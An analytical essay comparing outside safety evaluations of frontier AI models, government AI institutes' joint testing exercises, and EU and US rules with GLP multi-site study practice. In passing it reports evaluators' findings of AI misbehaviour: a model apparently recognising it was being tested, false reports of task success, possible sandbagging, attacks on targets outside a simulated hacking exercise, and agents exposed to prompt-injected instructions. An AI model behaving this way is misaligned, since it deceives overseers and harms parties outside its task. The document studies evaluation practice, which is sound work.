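The summary of SecureBio's work leaves out useful detail. OpenAI reported that the later checkpoint was the best, or among the best few, on tests of biological knowledge. In a longer report on two pre-release checkpoints, apparently those of GPT-5.5, SecureBio explains that two other models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, scored higher on two of these tests. Those two models had refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions, and their scores covered only the ones they answered. They might have done worse on the rest.

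The card is most readers' only source on CAISI's work. OpenAI wrote that CAISI found no broad increase in GPT-5.5's biological capabilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that answers even harmful requests. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. For hacking, CAISI's experts saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, while Irregular compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4. Because these comparisons use different earlier models, they can't be combined into one measure of how much more dangerous GPT-5.5 was than its predecessor.

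It is also unclear whether the evaluators had the same version of GPT-5.5. CAISI and AISI had a "representative launch checkpoint", and Apollo had a "representative checkpoint of the final model". These may be the same checkpoint, but OpenAI gave no identifier that would show whether they are. SecureBio's checkpoints differed slightly from the released model, on which it planned to repeat its tests.

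OpenAI also sells GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computing power for each answer. OpenAI generally treated safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro, although it ran some tests on Pro separately. The outside evaluators' summaries do not mention Pro. On April 24, a day after publishing the card, OpenAI (2026) added information about the safeguards for customers who use either version through its API, which in GLP terms means that the package changed after its first submission.

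### Questions that fall between the evaluators

Apollo's finding that GPT-5.5 sometimes seemed to suspect it was being tested may also matter for the other evaluators' results. Across all Apollo's tests, 22.1 percent of samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment evaluation, up from 17.3 percent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. If the model can recognize Apollo's tests, it might also recognize a biology exam or a simulated network and deliberately underperform. Apollo's own sandbagging results suggest that it did not, but OpenAI's summaries of the biology and cyber work do not address the possibility. Nobody was responsible for connecting the findings, as with the Greek overdose in the package of separate tomato studies.

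Other findings also appear only in their own sections. In assessing the risks of using GPT-5.5 inside the company, OpenAI draws on its own tests and experience. It says the model appears slightly more misaligned than its predecessors in most categories, but does not mention the false reports of success that Apollo saw in 29 percent of samples.

No outside evaluator covered AI self-improvement, the risk that a model could do the work of AI researchers. Three organizations tested hacking and two tested biology, while OpenAI relied on four tests of its own for self-improvement. The introduction to that part of the card says the results rule out a high level of capability "for GPT-5.4 Thinking", the previous model. OpenAI probably copied the passage from the earlier card and forgot to change the name. The results themselves cover GPT-5.5, so the mistake probably didn't affect safety, but GLP's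 QA staff look for mistakes of this kind.

The card lists OpenAI as its author and has no counterpart to a study director's signature. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found, based on an internal version of the company's report, that the cyber safeguards sufficiently minimized the risks. OpenAI is therefore responsible for the card as a whole, as a GLP sponsor is for a package of studies. None of the five evaluators has that responsibility, and a reader who finds a gap between two evaluators' work has no named person to ask about it.

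### What had changed by November

OpenAI's later cards cover more outside work on the model's behavior. The July card for GPT-5.6 has sections on AISI's tests of alignment and of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, and one on Apollo's sandbagging tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has sections on both evaluators. A second organization can now notice if Apollo's results look odd.

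OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has a change log, so readers can see later corrections. The contents list in Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), shows that OpenAI included misaligned behavior found by AISI. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes an account of a new test by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run laboratory work in a simulation, including changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms. OpenAI still chose what to include and presented the outside work in its own document.

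Evaluators are also publishing more of their findings themselves. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) was published with a technical report 25 days after the date on that model's card. AISI had asked the model only to complete a simulated hacking exercise, with its cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Anyone who read only the GPT-5.5 card in April would have missed this later comparison.

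SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is the clearest improvement. It gives the dates that are missing for most of the GPT-5.5 evaluations. SecureBio received access on October 26, sent preliminary findings on October 30, got updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. It published a summary on December 2, with a link to the full report, which includes a review of the work against AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for transparent outside assessments.

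This time every variant used the same checkpoint, and only the safeguards differed. In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help get dangerous DNA orders past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request.

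By contrast, all four variants scored between about 59 and 62 percent on a test of practical virology. A small difference between versions may therefore have little effect on a measurement of what a model knows, but a single update can make a test of its safeguards useless.

### Separate evaluations or one plan

The cyber evaluations of GPT-5.5 show why separate studies can be valuable. Irregular found that the model solved 7 of 11 long hacking scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4. AISI found an improvement using different tasks, and CAISI found at least a marginal one. A flaw in one organization's tasks could not explain all three results. If all three had followed a single plan with the same tasks and harness, one flaw might have produced all three results.

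Separate studies also limit the damage when something goes wrong. The faulty configuration spoiled AISI's check of the final safeguards but didn't affect Apollo's work. METR's decision about reward hacks changes only its own estimate. Under a shared plan, a bad scoring rule would distort every result.

A single study director would make it hard to keep the evaluators independent. GLP allows the sponsor to employ the study director, but outside evaluation would lose much of its value if an OpenAI employee directed AISI and CAISI. A director from one of the evaluators would need access to the others' secret test questions and unpublished results. The UK and US governments are also unlikely to let a private organization direct their national security tests. Agreeing on a plan would take time that evaluators may not have. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and METR normally needs at least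 one to two weeks for its time horizon test alone.

A single plan would have made someone responsible for the questions that nobody took on. A director who saw Apollo's results could have asked SecureBio and AISI to search their transcripts for signs of suspicion. The director could also have required every report to identify the checkpoint, and would have noticed that no outsider was testing for self-improvement. The plan would have named the evaluators in advance, making it obvious if one dropped out. METR warns readers not to treat its published estimates as a complete record of the most capable models, and nobody else keeps such a record for all the evaluators.

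A study director could not have forced OpenAI to delay GPT-5.5 until AISI had repeated its test. Under GLP, a study director cannot stop a company from selling its product either, but a regulator may refuse to accept the study. OpenAI faced no comparable refusal over the missing repeat test. The director could only have withheld a signature or signed a report that stated the problem, which OpenAI had already disclosed.

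Separate evaluations seem better for measuring capabilities, where different methods are useful and small differences between checkpoints may not change the result much. A single plan is better for testing safeguards, because they can change in the last days before a release and every result depends on the exact configuration. The plan could cover only the evaluators who test safeguards, and require one named person to confirm that somebody outside the company had tested the version the public would get. To confirm this for GPT-5.5, that person would have needed a corrected version for AISI to test and a few more days.

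## Joint testing by government AI institutes

The five outside evaluators of GPT-5.5 each followed their own plan, while government institutes have come closer to running one study together. Since 2024 the institutes have tested the same models, published joint reports and, in the largest exercise, divided the work among nine participants.

### Two institutes and one report

The American and British AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) were the first to take up joint testing. The American institute is now CAISI, and the British one is the AI Security Institute. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the two had a memorandum of understanding and had begun to set up joint tests.

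In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a report on OpenAI's o1, which they had also tested before its release. The table shows whose results they published.

| Subject | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | US only; the UK withheld its findings | US only |
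| Hacking | Both | Both |
| Software and AI development | Both | Both |
| Safeguards | Both | Not covered |

Each model had a single report, which contained two studies. The institutes used a similar agent design and advised each other on methods and interpretation, but each ran its own tests and described them in its own chapters. The title pages list the two institutes and no individuals.

Under this arrangement, nobody had to explain why the two institutes' hacking results for o1 differed. Both institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. US AISI used 40 public competition problems, of which o1 solved 45 percent and the best earlier model 35 percent. UK AISI used 47 problems, mostly its own. On those at the level of a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79 percent and the best earlier model 90 percent. At the next level, both models solved 46 percent.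 So o1 was ahead in the American tests and level or behind in the British ones. The institutes' summary of findings lists these results one after the other without explaining the difference. A study director would have had to discuss it before signing a conclusion about o1.

The early version of o1 that both institutes received also made mistakes in using tools and formatting its output. The institutes changed their prompts, added ways for the agent to recover from errors, and reran the full tests. They disclosed the problems and their changes, and warned that a better-optimized version might score higher.

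### Three institutes and a mathematics test

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three of them tested Meta's openly available model Llama-3.1 405B for the network's first meeting. They wanted to learn how to test together, so the model's already very good results on some tests did not matter much.

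The American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the scores.

| Institute | Mathematics (percent correct) | Reading (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
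| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores differed more than expected, given that all three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans had used the same examples. To find the cause, the teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and used different methods to extract the final answer. If the limit cuts a model off too early, or the scoring program looks for the answer in the wrong place, a correct solution is marked wrong.

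After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, perhaps because the British team used different examples.

Under GLP, none of this would have counted as a deviation, because no shared plan had fixed the length limit or the scoring program. The teams did record their choices as they made them, which helped them trace the problem. They also published Singapore's first score next to the corrected one, much as a GLP technician leaves a crossed-out entry legible. But if all three teams had used the same faulty program, nobody would have looked for a problem.

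The reading scores differed because the teams used different prompts. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving detailed instructions. The other teams gave basic instructions, to which Singapore added four examples. There was no error to correct, so the Network reported the range. Anyone who saw only one of the three scores could have misjudged the model by almost ten points.

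Only the US institute ran a third test, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the examples of reasoning were in English for every language tested, and members suggested that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### Ten languages, one operator

The second exercise, in early 2025, followed that suggestion. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine participants tested whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would refuse harmful requests in ten languages. The United States did not take part. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts.

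Singapore ran the models in every language and sent the answers to the other institutes, each of which scored one to three languages. Another AI model scored the answers too. Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different computing setups.

With one operator, the settings could no longer vary as they had in the mathematics test, so the main sources of variation were the translators and the people scoring the answers. The human scorers and the AI judge disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin, but on no more than 5 percent in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreement arose when the model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. Where the scores differed, the published results used the human one.

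The judge may have been worse at Japanese, or the Japanese scorers may have been stricter. It is hard to tell because most languages had only a few scorers. It is somewhat reassuring that, when an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different scores, the answers themselves differed in content in more than 80 percent of the cases checked.

The Cantonese test had a fault that no scorer could correct. Canada's institute had translated the prompts for readers from Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the prompt could not test this. Sending a draft plan to every site, as in the tomato trial, might have caught the problem.

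### Agents in nine languages

In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the same nine participants tested agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on hacking.

For the first strand, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the user meant well, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money, a trick called prompt injection. The rest were innocent requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, such as posting a list of messages that included a password.

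France and Kenya contributed tasks. Singapore ran two unnamed models, A and B, and the institutes scored the results in their own languages. Two other models acted as judges. This time the human scorers' sheets did not show the judges' verdicts, a change the scorers had asked for after the second exercise. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's scoring of the English tasks.

Model A behaved acceptably in about 46 percent of tasks on average and Model B in about 23 percent. The better judge disagreed with the human scorers in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the other judge in 23 to 41 percent.

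Translating the tools caused new problems, because a tool's code may accept only an exact word. In one Hindi task, an agent translated people's names into English, so the tool could not find them and the task failed. The other agent kept the Hindi names and succeeded. In Telugu, about 14 percent of Model A's tasks on leaks failed for technical reasons, compared with 1.3 percent in English.

Such failures can make a model look safer. Model B scored 8 points higher on leaks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought the model was probably just less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their grasp of it improved.

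Scores varied most on 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions. Kenya's team passed Model A on all 13 in Kiswahili, while Australia's team passed it on 4 in English and 1 in Mandarin. The language, the translation and often the scorers changed together, so readers cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed. To separate their effects, bilingual scorers could have marked the same answers in more than one language without knowing the other team's marks.

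### The hacking tests

In the second strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on 40 problems from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The American institute, CAISI, had used Cybench to test o1. The United States did not take part, but the teams used CAISI's version of Cybench.

The institutes first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts at each problem, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same tools and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Each institute then changed one thing at a time. This design resembles a GLP study plan more closely than anything in the earlier exercises did, because a difference from the baseline had a known cause. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis.

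Most changes mattered less than the teams had expected. Doubling the token limit hardly helped, though later models such as GPT-5.5 have benefited from much higher limits. Extra instructions to reason step by step lowered Model E's average on Intercode from 67.5 percent to about 62 percent, but a statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from prompts.

The test environment had some errors. One problem gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the environment in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. The models could still have solved these problems in other ways, but the published success rates may be too low.

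Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 percent between the lowest and highest temperature settings, while Model F's hardly changed. This may be partly because the teams restricted Model F to its 64 most likely next tokens but set no such limit for Model E. In their concluding recommendations, however, Seah and colleagues reverse the two models and write that Model F declined. UK AISI's public summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the mistake.

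### How close this comes to a multi-site study

| GLP multi-site study | US–UK tests | Network's third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| One study plan, approved before the work | Separate methods with some shared settings | Shared tasks, scoring rules and baseline, partly revised during the work |
| One study director for all sites | None; each institute ran its own tests | A lead institute for each strand |
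| A named principal investigator at each test site | No individuals on the title page | Contributors named without their roles |
| Every deviation recorded, assessed and reported | Main problems and fixes described | Problems discussed among institutes and described as limitations |
| A lead QA, independent of the study | Institutes' own staff reviewed the results | Some institutes checked others' scoring |
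| One report, signed by the study director | One unsigned report with separate results | One unsigned report with chapters by country |

The third exercise is the closer match, but its lead institutes had much less authority than a study director. They coordinated the work, wrote guides and settled questions through discussion. Official accounts also differ on who led the exercises, which the study plan would specify in a GLP study. For the third exercise, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) adds Japan as a leader alongside Singapore and the UK. For the second, Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders, whereas Vij and colleagues name only Singapore.

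A German study director cannot give orders to a Greek field station until the station's principal investigator agrees in writing to follow the study plan. Singapore's institute has no authority over Canadian civil servants, but governments could make a similar agreement for a single exercise. They would have less reason to refuse than in a national security test, because the Network's exercises mostly used public problems.

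The checks between institutes were useful, and the Australian scorers probably understood an agent's behavior better than a GLP inspector would have. But the scorers were taking part in the study, and nobody had the separate job of checking the final report against the scoring sheets.

### Two scores for the same answers

The third exercise included 25 innocent but risky requests, all about leaks. Singapore ran Model B once on the English versions, and teams in Australia and Japan checked the scoring. Model B passed 3 of the 25 tasks (12 percent) in Australia's chapter and 7 (28 percent) in Japan's.

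The teams agreed on clearer cases. Where the user was openly malicious, both scored Model B at 44 percent for fraud and 10 percent for leaks. The Australians mention four innocent tasks in which the model stopped midway or failed to finish using its tools, and the teams' results also differ by four tasks. They may have scored those runs differently, because a run that stopped midway might seem to qualify as a pass, a fail or "NA". An agent passed if it asked for necessary clarification and failed if it could not use its tools. Scorers could mark a run "NA" if a technical failure made its safety impossible to judge.

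A study director could have decided how to score broken runs, amended the plan to say so, and asked both teams to score the 25 answers again. The final report would then have contained one figure, or two with an explanation. A lead QA should have noticed that the scores conflicted and, without choosing between them, asked the study director to resolve the conflict. The task counts in the list of datasets add up to 158, two more than the institutes say they used, and the same check might have caught this smaller inconsistency too.

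The study director could also have ordered faulty tools repaired and the tests repeated. But some of the failures came from the model, and neither a study director nor a lead QA could have fixed those. If a model is too weak to finish a task, nobody can learn from that run whether a stronger version would finish it safely.

A common rule would not have made every judgment correct. For example, the scorers disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A study director could have made the scores consistent by imposing an answer, but people who disagreed with that answer would still interpret the results differently.

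Singapore and South Korea followed up with their own test for data leaks, which Singapore AISI announced in January in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). In their later paper, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) again warned that human and automated scores may conflict because opinions differ about a task and its context.

### What the 2026 guidance standardizes

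The members met in San Diego in December 2025, and the group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. This role covers the Network as a whole and does not make the UK responsible for any particular test, as a study director would be.

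The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is advice for outside evaluators who use existing tests and have a computer score the answers, and it covers the work from choosing a test to finding errors in it.

Much of the advice addresses problems that arose in the joint exercises. Evaluators should record the model version, the company serving it, the prompts, the settings and the exact version of their code, and keep full logs. They should start with small trial runs, read transcripts, report uncertainty, and check an AI judge against human scores on a representative sample. The Network also asks them to use separate sets of questions for improving their prompts and for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests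 using 70 to 80 percent of the questions to improve prompts and 20 to 30 percent for the final score.

The document distinguishes between scoring answers and producing them. Evaluators comparing models should always score answers the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on their aim, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. By that standard, the three reading scores from 2024 were all legitimate, but they measured different things.

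This advice would probably have helped Singapore find its mathematics error sooner. It would have helped less with the 25 agent tasks, because the Network largely left agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results to other guidance. Checking a judge against human scores also doesn't settle what to do when the humans disagree.

The Network built on NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated tests from CAISI, which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI (2026) said in February that it had recently released the draft for public comment. The Network took three design principles from the draft: make results comparable, make test conditions resemble real use, and control costs. It also refers readers to the draft for more detail on defining a test's purpose, choosing settings and writing the code.

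The Network's advice, including what it takes from the American draft, is all addressed to "evaluators" and does not divide duties among organizations. The glossary recommends preregistration, which means documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments before work with the model begins. This is close to a GLP study plan, but the definition does not say who should approve the experiments, or who may change them later if several institutes share the work.

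According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. They could use it to specify who resolves the disagreement when two institutes score the same run differently.

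## Rules on outside evaluators in Europe and the United States

Public rules on outside evaluators are newer and looser than the terms in the last three sections, which came mostly from contracts and informal cooperation. The European Union has a voluntary code backed by a binding law. California requires developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators. Congress has several bills but has passed none.

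### When Europe expects an outside evaluator

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps somebody build a biological weapon. It does not require an outside evaluator. The requirement to use one comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies can sign the code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

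A developer that has signed must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market. In addition to its own tests, it must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions.

A developer may go without outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the process or was on sale before the Code came out in July 2025. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that add no material risk. The exemption suits a small, cheap version of an existing model. A new flagship would rarely qualify, because companies release flagships when they score higher.

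The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not address cases where evaluators turn down the work because they object to the contract, so a developer whose terms they rejected might still claim the exception.

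To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. The developer judges whether a candidate meets these conditions and later explains its choice to the regulator.

Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. GLP has no such requirement. The Code does not limit how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer. Dependence probably begins somewhere between one fee among many and half the evaluator's income. METR takes no fees, but it cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, which a strict reader might call operational dependence. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant this, because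 it would disqualify every evaluator of unreleased models.

### What the evaluator and the regulator receive

The developer must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. Depending on the risk, access can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and a view of the model's internal workings. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5 and 15 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

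The developer may not store or analyze the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. OpenAI's contracts grant this kind of privacy only to some evaluators. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that it is hard to fully trust evaluators' independence or results if they lack privacy. A developer that sees the test questions could, for example, train its next model on them.

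By the time it releases the model, the developer must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report explains how the outside evaluators' input affected the decision to go ahead, or why there were no outside evaluators. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which let the regulator see a little of the raw data. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

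The developer attaches any available reports by the evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. Unlike a GLP sponsor, a developer could therefore sign a restrictive contract with an evaluator and then cite it as the reason for leaving out the report. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, it may also let the developer send a shorter interim report first and the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. A model could then be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees what the evaluators wrote.

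The Code gives better protection to evaluators who test a model after its release. The developer must give an adequate number of them free access, and it must not retaliate over what they publish if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. It normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. Neither the Code nor OpenAI's published contract excerpts set such a limit for tests before release, when the findings could still change the decision to release.

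As adopted in 2024, the Act let the Commission enforce its rules on general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is one way of showing compliance with the Act, so a signatory that skipped outside evaluation without a valid exception would not automatically owe a fine. The Commission would have to conclude that the developer had breached the Act itself, and the developer could argue that its own tests were good enough.

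### How much access is appropriate

The Code requires "appropriate" access to a model's internals and to information about it. Its definition of "appropriate" is so broad that the word could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a level of access for each of these standards. Tlaie also co-wrote the plan for a shared fund to pay evaluators.

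| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Ask questions and read the answers and reasoning, including on versions without safety training | The system prompt, the safeguards, and statements about the developer's own test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Also train the model further on the evaluator's own data and see how likely each token was | Also a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
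| AL3, "more innovative" | Also see and change the model's internal states | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues want deeper access mainly because it reduces false negatives, in which an evaluator misses a model's dangerous ability. An evaluator with the lowest level of access can only sample answers. Suppose a model gives usable weapon instructions in one of every 10,000 answers to a certain kind of request. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no dangerous ones. If users make a million such requests, the model will give about 100 dangerous answers. An evaluator who can see the probability of each token can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is, even if it never appears in the sample.

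Safeguards can also hide an ability. If the written reasoning doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or is only refusing, the evaluator can train the model on some examples of the task and see whether the ability appears.

A short deadline has a similar effect. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they may mistake a fault in their own software for a limit of the model. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

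Giving evaluators more access carries risks for the developer. An evaluator might use token probabilities to work out the model's size and structure, which are trade secrets. A longer evaluation can delay a release, and the model may change so much during it that the results no longer apply to the version on sale. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control the security risks, for example by keeping the model on their own servers. They have some evidence for AL2, because developers have already provided much of what it requires, though in separate projects. The case for AL3 is more speculative. White-box access, access to a model's internal states, has worked well on open models, but outside evaluators have not yet tried it on a closed one.

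Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the Code, though they acknowledge that best practice may not always be enough. It probably isn't enough for a new flagship model, because under the Code's preamble developers will often need at least the state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk, and sampling alone rarely can. Charnock and colleagues also read the 20 business days as a requirement, although the figure is only an example in the Code.

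### Disclosure in California and an accord in Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When a developer releases a new model, it must also summarize how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by disclosing that. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as hiding the fact that no outside evaluators were used.

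The federal government has an agreement with developers instead of a law. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal reported that companies face no penalties under it for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

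The companies have promised to hire auditors before anyone has fully defined what the new controls should monitor. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's reporting, noted that the "key areas" still lacked a complete definition. Under GLP, the study plan settles such questions before the work starts, but an AI auditor hired on December 31 may have to negotiate the audit's scope with the company paying for it.

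### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on the most capable models that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, but they differ in who would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it in November. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said in the announcement that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

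GLP has no such arrangement, since its inspectors do not run studies. A government evaluator inside a company would not depend on it for fees or future contracts, or need its permission to test a model. But the government would have to recruit people with the necessary skills, and an evaluator who worked for years in the same building as the developers might come to share their view of the risks. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

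Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would both rely on independent verification organizations. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. The original FRONTIER bill, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, already included independent audits and heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

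Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's report. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, which is also OpenAI's policy. Evaluators who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

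A study director under GLP has no such duty. If the solvent in the 90-day study had proved extremely poisonous, the laboratory would have reported this to the company, and GLP would not have required anyone to tell a regulator. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator's most alarming finding would reach the government even if the developer wanted to keep it confidential.

But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. An Anthropic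 spokesperson said the draft reflects policies the company has advocated since June.

| Measure | Who tests or audits | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Whoever the developer chooses, if anyone | Penalize a failure to disclose |
| White House accord (nonbinding) | Auditors the developer hires | Impose no penalty for a missed deadline |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Block a model that poses an imminent risk of specified harms |
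| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refuse approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Set safety standards and block a release |

### Who checks the evaluators

No authority inspects AI evaluators the way monitoring authorities inspect GLP laboratories. Under the EU Code, the developer decides whether an evaluator is qualified, and the AI Office learns of the choice from the developer's report. The registration in Anthropic's draft would at least give the government a list of evaluators, but it would not show whether their work is good.

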